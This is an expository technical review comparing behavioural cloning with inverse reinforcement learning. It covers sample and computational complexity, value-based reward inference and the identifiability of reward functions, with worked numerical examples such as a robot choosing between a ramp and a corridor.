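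Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy. Telling a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that does so 51% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, and a learner has the same difficulty with an expert's probabilities. The loss then falls only with the square root of the number of runs, roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \ln N}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices make the total reward vary. To halve the loss, the learner needs four times as many runs instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues prove that this dependence on $n$ and $\sigma^2$ is unavoidable in general, even for learners that can query the expert.

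### When fitting a reward is fitting a policy

IRL has its own learning procedures, so it might seem to need its own theory of sample complexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a common form of IRL is very closely related to cloning. It assumes that the expert follows a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. With $\beta$ as the weight of the bonus, and $Q_r$ and $V_r$ as the action and state values including the bonus, this policy is

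$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

There are two natural ways to fit the reward function $r$. Maximum likelihood picks the reward function whose soft-optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is cloning restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some candidate reward function. Entropy-regularised IRL picks the reward function under which the recorded runs fall least short of the best achievable value, $J^*(r)$, which also includes the bonus.

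The proof that connects them starts by taking the logarithm of the policy. For each step of a run, this gives

$$\beta \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[V_r(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t] - V_r(s_t)$$

When we add these equations up over a whole run, most of the state values cancel, which leaves the return decomposition:

$$J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \delta_t = -\beta \sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$$

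Here $\delta_t = V_r(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V_r(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]$ measures luck, that is, how much better the next state was than the agent could expect. Another such term covers the luck of the starting state. IRL minimises the first two terms on the left, and maximum likelihood minimises the right side, so the methods differ only by the luck in the recorded runs.

A choice between two levers with rewards of 1 and 0, for instance, involves no luck. With $\beta = 1$, the best achievable value is $\ln(e + 1)$, about 1.313, and the soft-optimal agent pulls the better lever with probability 0.731. A recorded pull of that lever gives a reward of 1, which is 0.313 below the best achievable value. This shortfall equals $-\ln 0.731$.

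Luck averages out to zero over infinitely many runs, so the two methods then pick the same reward functions. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, every $\delta_t$ is zero, and they agree on finite data too. The correspondence also works in the other direction. Any policy with bounded log-probabilities is soft-optimal for the reward function $r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and all state values are then zero, which removes the luck terms. Cloning with a class of such policies is therefore equivalent to IRL with this class of reward functions, even when transitions are random. These rewards merely restate the policy, much like the reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes. (Methods that train language models on preference data use a similar equivalence.)

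When transitions are random, the two methods differ in how hard the fitting problem is. $J^*(r)$ is convex because it is the maximum of many linear functions of the rewards. IRL subtracts only a linear term from it, so the IRL problem is also convex and any local minimum is a global one. The luck terms make the maximum-likelihood version non-convex in general, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider it unclear whether a program can solve it efficiently. They expect the maximum-likelihood version to need less data in some of these cases, and they leave open whether any method of this kind can be efficient to compute while using as little data as possible. Convexity doesn't guarantee that IRL runs quickly, because each update involves planning.

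They also improve the known rates for IRL. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as distance travelled and time spent on stairs, and different weights lead to different behaviour. Once there are enough runs, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, and so does the gap between the learned distribution over runs and the best one the class allows. Earlier results gave only $1/\sqrt{n}$. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward is in the class, the error is of order $d/n$, and no method can improve on this for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor. Cloning achieves the same order when the logarithm of the policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d$ features.

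The $1/n$ rate applies to the gap between the learner's distribution over runs and the expert's. A soft-optimal expert acts partly at random, so the learner's lost reward may still fall only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does for cloning.

### Choosing the smaller class

Neither approach, therefore, always needs fewer demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, IRL is preferable if a reward class with few parameters contains the expert's reward but the policy is hard to describe directly. Cloning is preferable if a simple policy class contains the expert and no reward function in the available class produces the expert's behaviour.

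A delivery robot's reward function might have only three weights, for distance, stairs and crowds, while its best route depends on the whole map. A driver who brakes whenever the car ahead is less than two seconds away follows a policy with one parameter, but a reward function for that driver might need to cover comfort, fuel, delay and the risk of a crash.

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compare cloning with a method that learns a reward function and a model of the environment. In each round, the learner runs its current policy and updates its model with the results. It looks for a reward function under which the expert's recordings score better than its own runs so far, then plans a new policy for that reward function using the most favourable model that fits the data. The learner never observes the true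 rewards, but it can run any number of rounds without the expert.

Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner may fall short of the expert by at most $\alpha$. With $N_\pi$ candidate policies and $N_R$ candidate reward functions, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the guarantees require this many demonstrations:

| Expert | Transitions | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
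|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\ln N_\pi / \alpha$ | $\ln N_R / \alpha$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $\ln N_\pi / \alpha$ | $\sigma^2 \ln N_R / \alpha^2$ |
| Random | Either | $\sigma^2 \ln N_\pi / \alpha^2$ | $\sigma^2 \ln N_R / \alpha^2$ |

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward. The second row differs because cloning only has to match the expert's actions, while adversarial imitation has to match how often the expert reaches each state, which depends partly on chance when transitions are random. If there is only one candidate reward function, the second method needs no demonstrations, because the learner already has the reward function.

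The slipping robot with a deterministic expert belongs in the second row. The variance of a total between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so for $\alpha = 0.01$, adversarial imitation with 10,000 possible goals needs up to about 23,000 demonstrations. Cloning needs up to 1.4 million if it searches every policy table, but only about 920 if it searches one policy for each goal. Which method needs fewer demonstrations therefore depends on how the designer restricts the policies. These are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer.

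In experiments with simulated robots, Li and colleagues gave each method 64 expert runs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the expert scored 3,609, their method 3,451 and cloning 2,857. On the much more complicated Humanoid, the expert scored 5,885, their method 5,816 and cloning 343. These results show how useful practice can be when demonstrations are scarce. They are weaker evidence for the value of learning a reward function, because the cloned policy had no practice, and another method that used both practice and a learned reward function scored only 2,014 on Humanoid.

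### Demonstrations compared with reward signals

An agent can also learn a policy without an expert to copy, by trying actions and observing the rewards. Du, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that this can take exponentially more data than copying an expert, even if the agent knows all the transitions and has an excellent representation of the optimal policy.

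Their worlds are like the tree in which a planner has to find the one rewarded leaf, but each state and action also has $d$ features. At every level of the tree, some weighted sum of these features ranks the best action above the other by a clear margin. In ordinary supervised learning, such a margin makes the weights easy to learn. But an agent that has to discover the rewards needs on the order of $2^H$ or $2^d$ runs, whichever is smaller, to find a policy within 1/4 of the best with probability 0.9.

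A single expert run shows the whole route to the best leaf. More generally, cloning needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations when the optimal policy has this linear form. An agent without an expert struggles because it doesn't know which states matter. With correct labels for the states along the best route, it would have an ordinary classification problem.

This result shows a difference between two sources of data. It doesn't favour policies over reward functions, since IRL also learns from demonstrations. It also shows that the same features can be much more useful for one purpose than for another. Du and colleagues point out that earlier work gives a method that needs only a polynomial number of runs if the features predict the optimal action values exactly and the world is deterministic. When an agent learns from rewards, a class that contains the right action values is therefore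 more useful than one that contains only the right policy.

One limitation of demonstrations is that the guarantees for cloning compare the learner with the expert, who may be far from optimal. An agent that learns from rewards can eventually do better than any available expert.

### When no candidate matches the expert

Most of these bounds assume a well-specified problem, in which the candidates include the expert's policy or reward function. If the expert in the grid always walks around a rug, a learner that considers only single goals will still infer the goal, but its planner will send the robot across the rug. A learner that considers only the rule "along the row, then along the column" makes the same mistake, and more recordings don't help either learner.

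Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error of entropy-regularised IRL approaches that of the closest reward function in the class, still at a rate of $1/n$. But they measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes very large if a candidate gives a tiny probability to something the expert occasionally does. This measure can therefore rank a candidate that is right nearly all the time below one that is only roughly right everywhere.

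When no candidate policy matches the expert exactly (misspecification), the error from cloning can again grow with the horizon. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this for imitation in general and for language models, which clone text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It measures the difference between two distributions by their squared Hellinger distance, which is never more than 2. The paper constructs cases where the best candidate is very close to the expert over whole sequences, but the candidate that cloning picks has a squared distance larger by a factor that grows with the horizon. If the best squared distance is 0.001 and sequences have 100 steps, the cloned policy's can be around 0.1.

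The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator that compares candidates over whole sequences stays within a constant factor of the best squared distance, whatever the horizon, but the search it requires is impractical for large classes. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, even one that queries the expert, incurs a factor proportional to the horizon in the worst case. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simple class of sequence models. With only two possible tokens, a learner can reduce the factor from $H$ to about $H/K$ for any fixed $K$, but the computation grows quickly with $K$.

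Misspecification often has a physical cause. A robot may have a lower camera or fewer joints than the person it copies, so it can't reproduce everything the person does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a learner has to interact with the environment because it will inevitably make some mistakes. Recordings of a competent expert rarely show the consequences of mistakes, so the robot can't tell from them whether missing a turn would do less harm than clipping a kerb.

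## The computing cost of inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inferring a reward function can take a lot of computation even when the learner has all the demonstrations it needs. Behavioural cloning scores a candidate policy using the probability the policy gives to each recorded action. A reward function doesn't contain these probabilities, so most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function to find the behaviour it leads to before they can score it.

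### Planning inside the loop

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual structure of inverse reinforcement learning as a two-player game. One player looks for a reward function under which the expert does better than the learner, and the other looks for a policy that does well under that reward function.

```
input: expert's runs, candidate reward functions F, number of rounds N
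start with any policy π_1
for i = 1 to N:
    f_i     = the reward function in F that gives the expert the largest
              lead over the average of π_1, ..., π_i
              (plus a term that prevents sudden jumps between rounds)
    π_{i+1} = the soft-optimal policy for f_i      <- a full planning problem
return the policy with the lowest error on runs kept aside for testing
```

For the robot with slipping wheels, planning for one reward function took about 83 million multiplications, or about a second. Planning once per round for 1,000 rounds takes about 17 minutes, though the planner can save some time by starting each round from the previous round's values. Planning for each of the 10,000 possible goals would take nearly three hours. By comparison, cloning a table of moves from 1,000 runs of 100 steps takes 100,000 additions.

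A few minutes or hours of computing may not matter, but the loop repeats the planning in every round, so slow planning can make the total time very long. In the factored world with 40 yes-or-no variables, one sweep of value iteration took more than an hour. At the same discount factor, planning once would take about five weeks, and 1,000 rounds would take nearly a century.

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to find a good policy for each candidate reward function by trial and error. Swamy and colleagues show that in the worst case, getting within half of the best possible value this way takes a number of interactions that grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon. With 4 actions and 30 steps, that is about $10^{18}$. They find it counterintuitive that the method turns the fairly easy problem of copying an expert into a series of harder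 ones.

### Starting from the expert's states

The demonstrations also show which states a good policy passes through, but the loop above does not use this information for planning. In the tree with 30 levels and a single rewarded leaf, a learner that always starts at the root may have to try about a billion routes. If the expert's run ends at that leaf, the learner can start one step before the end, try both actions and keep the better one. It can then do the same from two steps before the end, and so on back to the root, for a total of 60 trials.

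One of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms works backwards like this and fits a separate policy for each time step. Another starts at random points in the expert's runs and fits a single policy. In both, the number of interactions per round grows only polynomially with the horizon. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner only needs to do as well as the expert under each candidate reward function. It may still miss the best policy for a candidate, since that policy might lead to places the expert never visits.

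The disadvantage is that errors can compound, as they can in cloning, so the learner's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. In standard IRL the learner practises whole runs, and its loss grows only linearly. Swamy and colleagues therefore also tested a mixture, FILTER, which starts some runs from the expert's states and the rest from the beginning. With 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER found good policies significantly faster than a strong version of standard IRL in four of five simulated environments. In the walking tasks, starting half the runs from the expert's states worked better than starting all of them there, but starting all there worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. Starting runs from the expert's states requires a simulator that can put the learner in any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

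### Reading values off behaviour

Other methods avoid repeated planning by using the Bellman equation in the opposite direction. Computing rewards from values takes only one subtraction for each state and action:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

A learner that can estimate the values from recorded behaviour therefore doesn't need to plan.

Economists worked on this problem before computer scientists named it IRL. In 1987, John Rust published a model of how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company, decided when to replace engines. Running costs rise with mileage, so each month Zurcher weighed them against the cost of a replacement. Rust's estimation method searches over possible costs and, for each set it tries, solves the Bellman equation to find how often someone with those costs would replace an engine at each mileage.

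The model also gives each action a random extra value that Zurcher sees and the researcher doesn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if these extras follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values, the resulting choices are exactly those of a soft-optimal policy. With the weight of the randomness bonus set to 1, this means

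$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this relationship to infer values from choices. If we subtract one action's equation from another's, $V(s)$ cancels, so the logarithm of the odds between two choices equals the difference in their values. For example, if Zurcher replaced 5% of the engines at a given mileage each month, keeping such an engine would be worth $\ln 19$, or about 2.9 units, more than replacing it.

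The next step is particularly easy for engine replacement. A new engine starts at zero miles regardless of the old one's mileage, so $Q(s, \text{replace})$ is the same for every mileage, and $V(s)$ equals this constant minus $\log \pi(\text{replace} \mid s)$. If Zurcher replaced 5% of engines at one mileage and 20% at a higher one, a bus at the lower mileage would be worth about 1.4 units more ($\ln 4$). With data on how quickly buses add miles, the researcher can then calculate the running cost at every mileage, up to a constant, without solving a planning problem.

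This method needs good estimates of the choice probabilities in every state. If the records contain only three replacements at some mileage, one more would change the logarithm of the estimated replacement probability by about 0.3. Rust's method is slower, but it depends less on any one frequency because it fits a few cost parameters to all the data at once.

### One classification and a few regressions

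The 2025 method, now called GenPQR, extends this idea to large or continuous sets of states and actions. It first estimates $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ by classification, which here is ordinary cloning. As in the equivalence between cloning and IRL, these log-probabilities are already a valid reward function, under which every state has value 0.

They aren't the only one, however. For any function $c(s)$, the reward function

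$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid s,a]$$

leads to the same soft-optimal policy. To choose between these reward functions, the researcher has to add an assumption, such as "doing nothing always has reward 0". More generally, the researcher picks a reference policy $\mu$ and specifies the average reward $g(s)$ that its actions earn in each state. Averaging the formula for $r$ over $\mu$ then gives

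$$c(s) = g(s) - \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, \mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid s,a]$$

This looks like the Bellman equation without the maximum over actions. It describes the value of following one fixed policy with known rewards, so it's linear and has a single solution. In the grid, solving it takes at most about as much work as planning once.

We can check this with the two levers, which had rewards of 1 and 0. The soft-optimal agent's log-probabilities were $-0.313$ and $-1.313$. There is only one step, so if we assume that the worse lever has reward 0, $c$ must be 1.313. Adding $c$ to both log-probabilities recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

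When there are too many states for a table, GenPQR solves an equivalent equation for the action values of $\mu$ by repeated regression, which means fitting a function that predicts a number. Each regression uses the previous one's predictions for the next state and multiplies the error left from the initial guess by the discount factor $\gamma$. Reducing this error to 1% of its original size takes 44 regressions with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 460 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

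For some purposes, the learner can skip the regressions altogether. Over a whole run, the terms that contain $c$ add up to

$$\big[c(s_0) - \gamma c(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[c(s_1) - \gamma c(s_2)\big] + \dots = c(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore gains the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies doesn't depend on $c$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states as a theorem that $\log \pi$ can be used as the reward function to compare policies in the same environment with the same discount factor. But the choice of $c$ matters if the environment or the discount factor changes. The reward function that takes the least computation to infer therefore lacks the advantage people most often claim for reward functions, that they transfer to new environments.

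GenPQR works less well when the expert is nearly deterministic, because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate. It also produces a reward function for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even if the agent was not pursuing one.

The published experiments compare GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which learns its values only from steps where the agent took a particular reference action. With 40 actions and 2,500 recorded runs, DeepPQR's mean squared error was above 4, while GenPQR's was below 0.5. In a separate comparison, GenPQR took about 30% less time than DeepPQR. Both methods started from a policy that an adversarial IRL program had already fitted, so the timings don't measure how much computation GenPQR saves compared with the nested loop.

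### Is IRL harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, also work from values to rewards, but they describe all the suitable reward functions at once. Choose any value $V(s)$ for each state and any penalty $A(s,a) \geq 0$ for each action that the expert never takes. The reward function

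$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the expert sometimes takes } a \text{ in } s \\ A(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

then makes the expert optimal, and every reward function that does so has this form. (Zhao and colleagues use a finite horizon without discounting, so the values and penalties can also depend on the step.) The learner therefore needs to estimate only the transition probabilities and which actions the expert takes, and it can do both by counting.

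Their algorithm also subtracts an amount from the estimated rewards, which is larger where the data are sparse. With high probability, the estimates never exceed the true rewards, so estimation errors don't steer a planner towards poorly explored states by making their rewards look too high. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs a polynomial number of recorded runs, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

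The conclusion holds only if the states fit in a list and the recordings cover the states that matter for the policy in question. If the learner sees only samples of the expert's actions, the general guarantee also requires that any action the expert might take have more than a tiny probability. Even then, inference may need up to roughly S times as many runs as reinforcement learning usually requires, where S is the number of states. The output is a family of reward functions, so the designer still has to choose one and plan with it.

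### Exploration without labels

Reinforcement learning is itself computationally demanding. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, compare it with regression in environments where an agent sees complicated observations, such as camera images, each generated by one of a small number of hidden states. Each observation determines the hidden state, but the agent doesn't know how to decode it. In regression, the agent receives observations with labels that depend, on average, only on the hidden state, and has to predict the label of a new observation. In exploration, the agent has no labels or rewards and has to find policies that reach every reachable hidden state.

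Their argument uses a standard cryptography problem called learning parities with noise. The task is to find a secret string of bits from samples. Each sample consists of a random string and one extra bit, which records whether the number of positions where the random and secret strings both have a 1 is odd or even. This extra bit is wrong with probability $1/2 - \delta$. Golowich and colleagues assume that for small $\delta$, the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$.

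In their introductory example, the hidden state is 0 or 1, and the agent chooses 0 to keep it or 1 to flip it. To be sure of ending in state 0, the agent has to choose the action equal to the current state, so it must learn to decode its observations. Part of each observation is a noisy parity sample with the hidden state added to its last bit. (Another part contains the state in encrypted form, so that someone who knows the secret can decode it.)

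With a correct label, the learner can subtract the hidden state and recover an ordinary parity sample, whose last bit is wrong with probability 0.49 when $\delta = 0.01$. Without labels, the learner has to combine the two observations from the same run to cancel the hidden state. This also combines their noise, so the resulting bit is wrong with probability 0.4998. In general, the gap between the error probability and 1/2 shrinks from $\delta$ to about $\delta^2$, which by assumption can make the problem far harder. Golowich and colleagues extend the argument to longer tasks and prove that for any fixed polynomial, there are worlds where exploration takes longer than regression by at least that factor.

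They also study agents that do receive rewards. Under a different cryptographic assumption, they construct worlds that have short optimal policies but where no efficient algorithm can learn a good policy, even if it can use a program that solves regression problems instantly. Every fixed sequence of actions in these worlds produces the same distribution over hidden states, so the agent can't generate useful labels by comparing what different actions lead to.

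Demonstrations can supply the missing labels. In the introductory example, an expert who always reaches state 0 takes the action equal to the hidden state, so the recorded actions are perfect labels and cloning is the easier, supervised problem. An IRL method with the same recordings can run into the exploration problem in every round if it practises each candidate reward function from scratch. Starting the practice runs from the expert's states reduces this risk. Golowich and colleagues note that reinforcement learning reduces to regression if the data already cover the relevant states, if the world is deterministic, or if each run has only one step.

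A learner with labels from demonstrations might still fail, though, because in the worlds with the free regression program, regression without that program is intractable too.

### Can human behaviour be too hard to fit?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim, namely that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect samples of situations and human responses and use any learning method. The engineer must find a program, below a given size, that picks an appropriate response slightly more often than chance. Even this only has to work with a small probability that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

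Their proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara analysed in 2022. A source produces strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which. Hirahara showed that this is intractable. If the engineer had an efficient learning method, they could run it on the source several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. A program that beat chance would show the first case holds, and repeated failure would indicate the second. An efficient method for learning human-like behaviour would therefore solve Hirahara's problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. In their view, AI systems built in the near future can at best be "decoys" that differ greatly from people when tested rigorously.

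Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that "distribution" has two different meanings in the argument. The engineer's samples come from human behaviour, but the source in Hirahara's problem can be almost anything. A method might learn from people and fail on artificial sources designed to be difficult. If the theorem is about methods that learn from any source, it shows only that some functions can't be learned efficiently, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would work if human-like behaviour were replaced with "recognising images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks learn that task well.

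Guerzhoy also discusses how someone might repair the proof. They would need to define human behaviour mathematically and account for learning methods whose built-in biases happen to suit that behaviour. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so another approach could be to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but such cases have little to do with whether a system behaves like a human. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable.

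His main objection seems right. The theorem rules out a learning method that works for every source of behaviour, but applying it to human behaviour would require a further proof that people are among the hard sources. The theorem also doesn't favour either policies or reward functions, because the engineer's program can be of any kind, including a planner with a learned reward function.

### Choices that hide the difficulty of choosing

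Even if a person solves computationally hard problems, their choices may not show it. Economists usually assume that consumers buy the goods that maximise their utility within a budget, a problem that is computationally hard in the worst case. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) proved that if a set of purchase data is consistent with some utility maximiser, it is also consistent with one whose utility function can be maximised in strongly polynomial time.

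A simple construction helps explain how this is possible. Suppose we have 1,000 receipts from a consumer who maximises a complicated utility function. We rank the 1,000 baskets from worst to best by that function, and define the new utility of any basket as the rank of the best recorded basket it contains. To maximise this utility, a program checks which recorded baskets are affordable and picks the one with the highest rank. It never finds a better basket than the one the consumer bought, because the consumer would have preferred that one too. The new utility function therefore fits every receipt, but it may predict the next purchase badly, because under it the consumer never gains by buying anything that isn't already on a receipt.

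This is compatible with Camara's theorems because a researcher sees choices from only a limited number of menus, whereas the theorems limit the utility functions that an agent can efficiently maximise on every menu in a very large class. As Echenique and colleagues point out, making rational choices can be easier than solving the optimisation problem that economists use to define rational choice. A learner fitting a consumer's past purchases can therefore always choose a utility function that is easy to maximise, but it needs further assumptions or more data to know whether that function will predict what the consumer does next.

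## What behaviour leaves undetermined about a reward function

A researcher can test a policy directly against recorded behaviour, but can test a reward function only through the policy that a planner computes from it. If two reward functions lead to the same policy, no amount of recorded behaviour from that environment can distinguish them. They may still lead to different behaviour when the environment changes, and handling such changes is the main reason for wanting a reward function.

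### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a large family of such reward functions in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the difference in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot is in a hall, and its run ends when it reaches its charging dock. It can take a steep ramp straight to the dock for a reward of 5, or go through a corridor and earn 10 on reaching the dock. From the corridor it can also turn back to the hall. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potentials be 2 for the hall, 20 for the corridor and 0 for the dock.

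| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Hall to dock | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Corridor to dock | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Corridor to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 20 = −18.2 | −18.2 |

Under the original rewards, the corridor route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the ramp 5. Under the new ones, the corridor route is worth 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 and the ramp 3. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of the hall, so the robot still chooses the corridor by a margin of 4. In the corridor, the totals for both options fall by 20, so the choice there doesn't change either. Yet anyone who saw only the new rewards would conclude that entering the corridor is good for the robot and reaching its dock is bad.

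Designers speed up learning with shaping, which adds rewards that can guide an agent towards its goal. They have to subtract the potential of the state the agent leaves. If a designer gives the robot a reward of 3 for each entry into the corridor without this subtraction, the robot can earn about 15.8 by shuttling between hall and corridor forever, but only 12 by going on to the dock.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change of this kind other than shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a wrong policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even with certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions.

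In a single environment, an expert who always takes the best action reveals even less about the reward function. The corridor route is best whether the ramp gives a reward of 5 or 8, so the expert takes it in both cases. A soft-optimal expert's choice frequencies would differ between the two.

### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward function a soft-optimal expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. They assume that the learner knows the expert's policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the weight of the randomness bonus. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. They prove that these are the state values,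 and that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. In the grid of 10,000 cells with 4 moves, behaviour determines 30,000 of the 40,000 numbers.

The free numbers exist because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to, and the policy reveals only the total. An agent with a different discount factor weighs the two parts differently. Suppose we also watch a more impatient robot with the same reward function and $\gamma = 0.4$. Under the original rewards, the corridor route is worth 4 and the ramp 5, so the robot takes the ramp. Under the shaped rewards in the table, the corridor route is worth 12 and the ramp 3, so it takes the corridor. We can therefore reject one of the two reward functions by seeing which route this robot takes.

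Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two soft-optimal agents with the same reward function but sufficiently different discount factors or transitions determines the rewards up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this fails when some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second change the rewards in exactly the same way.

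The environments may have to differ a lot, as the grid shows. Suppose we watch the expert in the open grid, and again after a wall is put up between two neighbouring cells. A potential can now go undetected only if it gives those two cells the same number, which removes one free number and leaves 9,999. Changing the discount factor instead leaves only the constant undetermined, provided that the robot stays where it is when it pushes against the outer wall. But we can rarely change a person's discount factor, and a small change helps little. If the two factors are 0.90 and 0.89, solving for the values means dividing by 0.01, so errors in the estimated policies can grow a hundredfold. Cao and colleagues also warn about this sensitivity.

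One environment is enough to determine the rewards up to a constant if they depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. The open grid meets this linking condition, again because the robot can stay in place by pushing against the outer wall. If every move had to take the robot to a neighbouring cell, and the cells were coloured like a chessboard, it would alternate between black and white cells. Adding $x$ to the reward of every black cell and subtracting $x/\gamma$ from that of every white one would then not change its behaviour.

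### Planning again after a change

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a rule fitted to past behaviour may fail when a government changes its regulations. This is a well-known reason for learning the rewards and not just the policy, because a researcher who knows what people want can work out how they will respond to the change.

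The grid shows the same advantage. Suppose the goal is in column 100, and the policy table sends the robot along its row first and then along the column. Someone builds a wall between columns 50 and 51, with a single gap in row 1. Only 99 table entries are now wrong, the ones in column 50 that send the robot into the wall. But from 4,950 of the 10,000 cells, the robot reaches one of these entries and pushes against the wall forever. A planner with the goal and the new map searches outward from the goal once and finds a shortest route from every cell.

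An expert can correct all 99 entries in the policy table in one run by starting at the far end of column 50 and driving to the gap. Planning has a bigger advantage if walls move often or the expert is no longer available.

The planner in this comparison has the true reward function. A planner with an inferred one can fail badly. Suppose the corridor door jams, so that a robot that tries to enter the corridor stays in the hall. Under the original rewards, trying the door gives no reward, so the robot takes the ramp. But a learner that scores pairs of states and actions may have inferred the shaped rewards, which give 16 for the action "take the corridor". Its planner then makes the robot push at the jammed door forever, for a total discounted reward of 16/(1 − 0.9) = 160.

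Ng and colleagues' formula avoids this error because it bases the reward on where the robot ends up. Staying in the hall gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so pushing forever is worth −2 and the ramp is still worth 3. With the same discount factor, a reward function in this form is as good as the original under any transitions. But the demonstrations can't show which form is right, because pushing always led to the corridor in the old environment.

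Ng and Russell's description of reward functions as "robust" and "transferable" therefore holds for the expert's own reward function if the expert would want the same things in the new environment. A reward function inferred from one environment has these properties only if the assumption used to select it was correct. Field tests of transfer are needed to find out how often such assumptions hold for people.

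### Choosing one of the compatible reward functions

A designer who has demonstrations from only one environment, but has to act in another, must choose a policy without knowing which of the compatible reward functions is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to do this. Many methods pick any compatible reward function, which may be the wrong one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the compatible reward functions, which can be very cautious and is generally hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss over those reward functions.

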